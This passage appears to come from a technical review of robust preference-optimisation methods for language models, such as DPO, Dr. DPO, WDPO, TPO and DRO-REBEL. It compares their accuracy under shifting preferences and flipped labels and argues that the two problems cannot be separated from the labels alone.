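| Qwen2.5-0.5B, DPO | 86.87 | 81.80 | 83.17 | 82.93 | 82.60 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Dr. DPO | 84.81 | 81.65 | 82.75 | 82.24 | 81.27 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, WDPO | 84.87 | 82.72 | 85.08 | 84.01 | 84.21 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, TPO | 86.95 | 84.61 | 85.47 | 85.44 | 85.25 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, DPO | 88.75 | 88.23 | 87.81 | 86.91 | 87.44 |
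| Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. DPO | 84.16 | 84.65 | 83.73 | 82.87 | 85.51 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, WDPO | 87.53 | 87.24 | 87.78 | 85.28 | 86.71 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, TPO | 90.57 | 89.11 | 89.14 | 88.25 | 88.31 |

Jian and Yang also rank seven methods, three of them partial versions of TPO, on average and worst-group accuracy in all five settings. Dr. DPO has the worst average rank on both models, with 6.50 on Qwen and 7.00 on Llama, where it comes last every time. WDPO ranks above DPO on Qwen (3.20 against 5.30) but below it on Llama (5.80 against 4.15). Its benefit therefore depends on the model, even when preferences change, which is the problem it was designed for.

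Dr. DPO comes last when the preferences change, but it was already behind without the change. On Llama it trails DPO by 4.6 points with no shift and by 4.0 with one. Its accuracy also falls less than DPO's under shift, by 1.3 points against 1.8 on Llama and by 2.6 against 3.9 on Qwen. In theory, a favourable-case loss can do badly under shift, but these results do not show that it is especially sensitive.

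The deficit may arise because the labels follow the reward model exactly, so every label that Dr. DPO discounts as implausible is correct. This would fit Wu and colleagues' explanation of Dr. DPO's lead on the original HH labels, but the models and training settings differ too much for the comparison to be strong evidence.

TPO's advantage differs between the two model families. The next table shows TPO's lead over DPO in average accuracy, in percentage points, and includes two larger models.

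| Model | Lead with no shift | Lead when preferences shift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.1 | 6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | 4.6 |

On Qwen, TPO's lead grows under shift, as we would expect if it protects against shift. On Llama, the lead shrinks slightly, so TPO seems to be a better way to train that model in general.

The part of TPO designed for changes in the labels contributed surprisingly little. Used alone on Qwen2.5-0.5B, it reached 83.3% when the preferences shifted, barely above DPO's 82.9%. The part that perturbs prompts reached 85.0%. The label part limits confidence in every preference equally and cannot account in advance for anger in particular becoming more important.

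The shift from fear to anger was also mild. Llama trained with DPO still ranked 87% of comparisons correctly after the weights on the two emotions had swapped, so a text that scored well under one mixture must usually have scored well under the other. Users whose preferences conflicted with the annotators' would be a much harder test.

### Two related methods

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) mainly addresses changes in the prompts. It uses total-variation distance, which measures the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. In each batch, the worst-case distribution within radius ρ moves a share ρ of the weight from the pairs with the lowest losses to the pair with the highest loss. With 64 pairs and ρ = 0.2, the highest-loss pair gets almost 14 times its normal weight. If that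 pair is mislabelled, the wrong label carries more than a fifth of the weight in the update.

Gemma-2B was trained on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, and its accuracy was measured on new pairs from that dataset and on two other datasets, HHH Alignment and MT-Bench.

| Loss | Unified-Feedback | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.9% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| Robust DPO, ρ = 0.2 | 61.7% | 69.0% | 62.5% |
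| Robust DPO, ρ = 0.4 | 62.2% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| Robust DPO, ρ = 0.8 | 64.4% | 70.6% | 63.5% |
| Robust DPO, ρ = 1 | 64.5% | 64.5% | 62.5% |

Moderate radii help on MT-Bench, but the largest gain, 3.6 points, is on the training dataset, where the distribution has not shifted. So, as with ArmoRM, some of the benefit must come from something other than robustness to shift.

The same weighting had a very different effect on separate reward models. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs, average accuracy rose from 72.3% to 72.9% at radius ρ = 0.2, then fell to 61.0% at ρ = 0.4 and 46.4% at ρ = 1, below the 50% expected from guessing. Mandal and colleagues attribute the decline to guarding against too large a class of shifts. Wrong labels could have contributed, because a large radius lets a single pair dominate each batch, but the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of hard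 pairs with correct labels.

DRO-REBEL, the method in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, replaces the yes-or-no label with the numerical difference in reward between two answers. At each round, the current policy generates two answers, a reward model scores them, and training fits the change in the policy's log-ratios to the difference in score. The robust versions minimise the worst-case squared error over a Wasserstein, KL or chi-squared ball. Sahu and Wells report that DRO-REBEL outperforms earlier robust and non-robust methods on the emotion and ArmoRM tests and on HH. They also state that their faster convergence rate extends to WDPO and KLDPO.

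Their theory allows noise in the rewards as long as it averages to zero, which the noise from flips does not. If a share ε of the reward differences have the wrong sign, a true difference of Δ becomes (1 − 2ε)Δ on average, so at ε = 0.2 a difference of 1 becomes 0.6. The KL version would also react more strongly to such errors than KLDPO does, because its weights grow exponentially with the squared error, whereas KLDPO's loss grows only in proportion to the margin when the policy strongly contradicts a label.

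### Why the labels cannot separate shift from error

None of these experiments deliberately includes the case that should hurt a worst-case loss most, in which a policy has learnt the right pattern and is then trained on wrong labels. Success under shift is therefore weak evidence that a method tolerates flipped labels. At most, it suggests that the method avoids fitting the training preferences too closely, which may limit the damage from wrong labels but also limits what the policy learns from correct ones.

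Robustness to changing preferences can conflict with robustness to wrong labels. Suppose 80% of the labels for a comparison favour answer 1 and 20% favour answer 2. In the first scenario, the 20% come from people who sincerely prefer answer 2, and people who share that view will make up 60% of later users. In the second, the 20% are mistakes, and everyone prefers answer 1. The dataset is the same in both scenarios, so each loss produces the same policy. The table shows the ideal policies and their average DPO loss on correctly labelled preferences from later users.

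| Policy | Probability it gives to preferring answer 1 | Loss if the minority is sincere and grows | Loss if the minority labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, no training | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 67% | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| DPO | 80% | 1.05 | 0.22 |
| Dr. DPO, β' = 2 | 94% | 1.72 | 0.06 |

When preferences shift but labels are correct, DPO, Dr. DPO and KLDPO rank in the reverse of their order with wrong labels, and KLDPO moves from last to first. The untrained reference model does better than all three under the shift, so tests of this kind need to include it.

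Collecting more labels from the same annotators or using a better loss function would not separate the two scenarios. Knowing who gave each label helps somewhat, because random errors should be spread across annotators, while a sincere minority should be the same people disagreeing consistently. But annotators who share a bias also disagree consistently, so a developer who relabels a sample must first decide what counts as a better answer.
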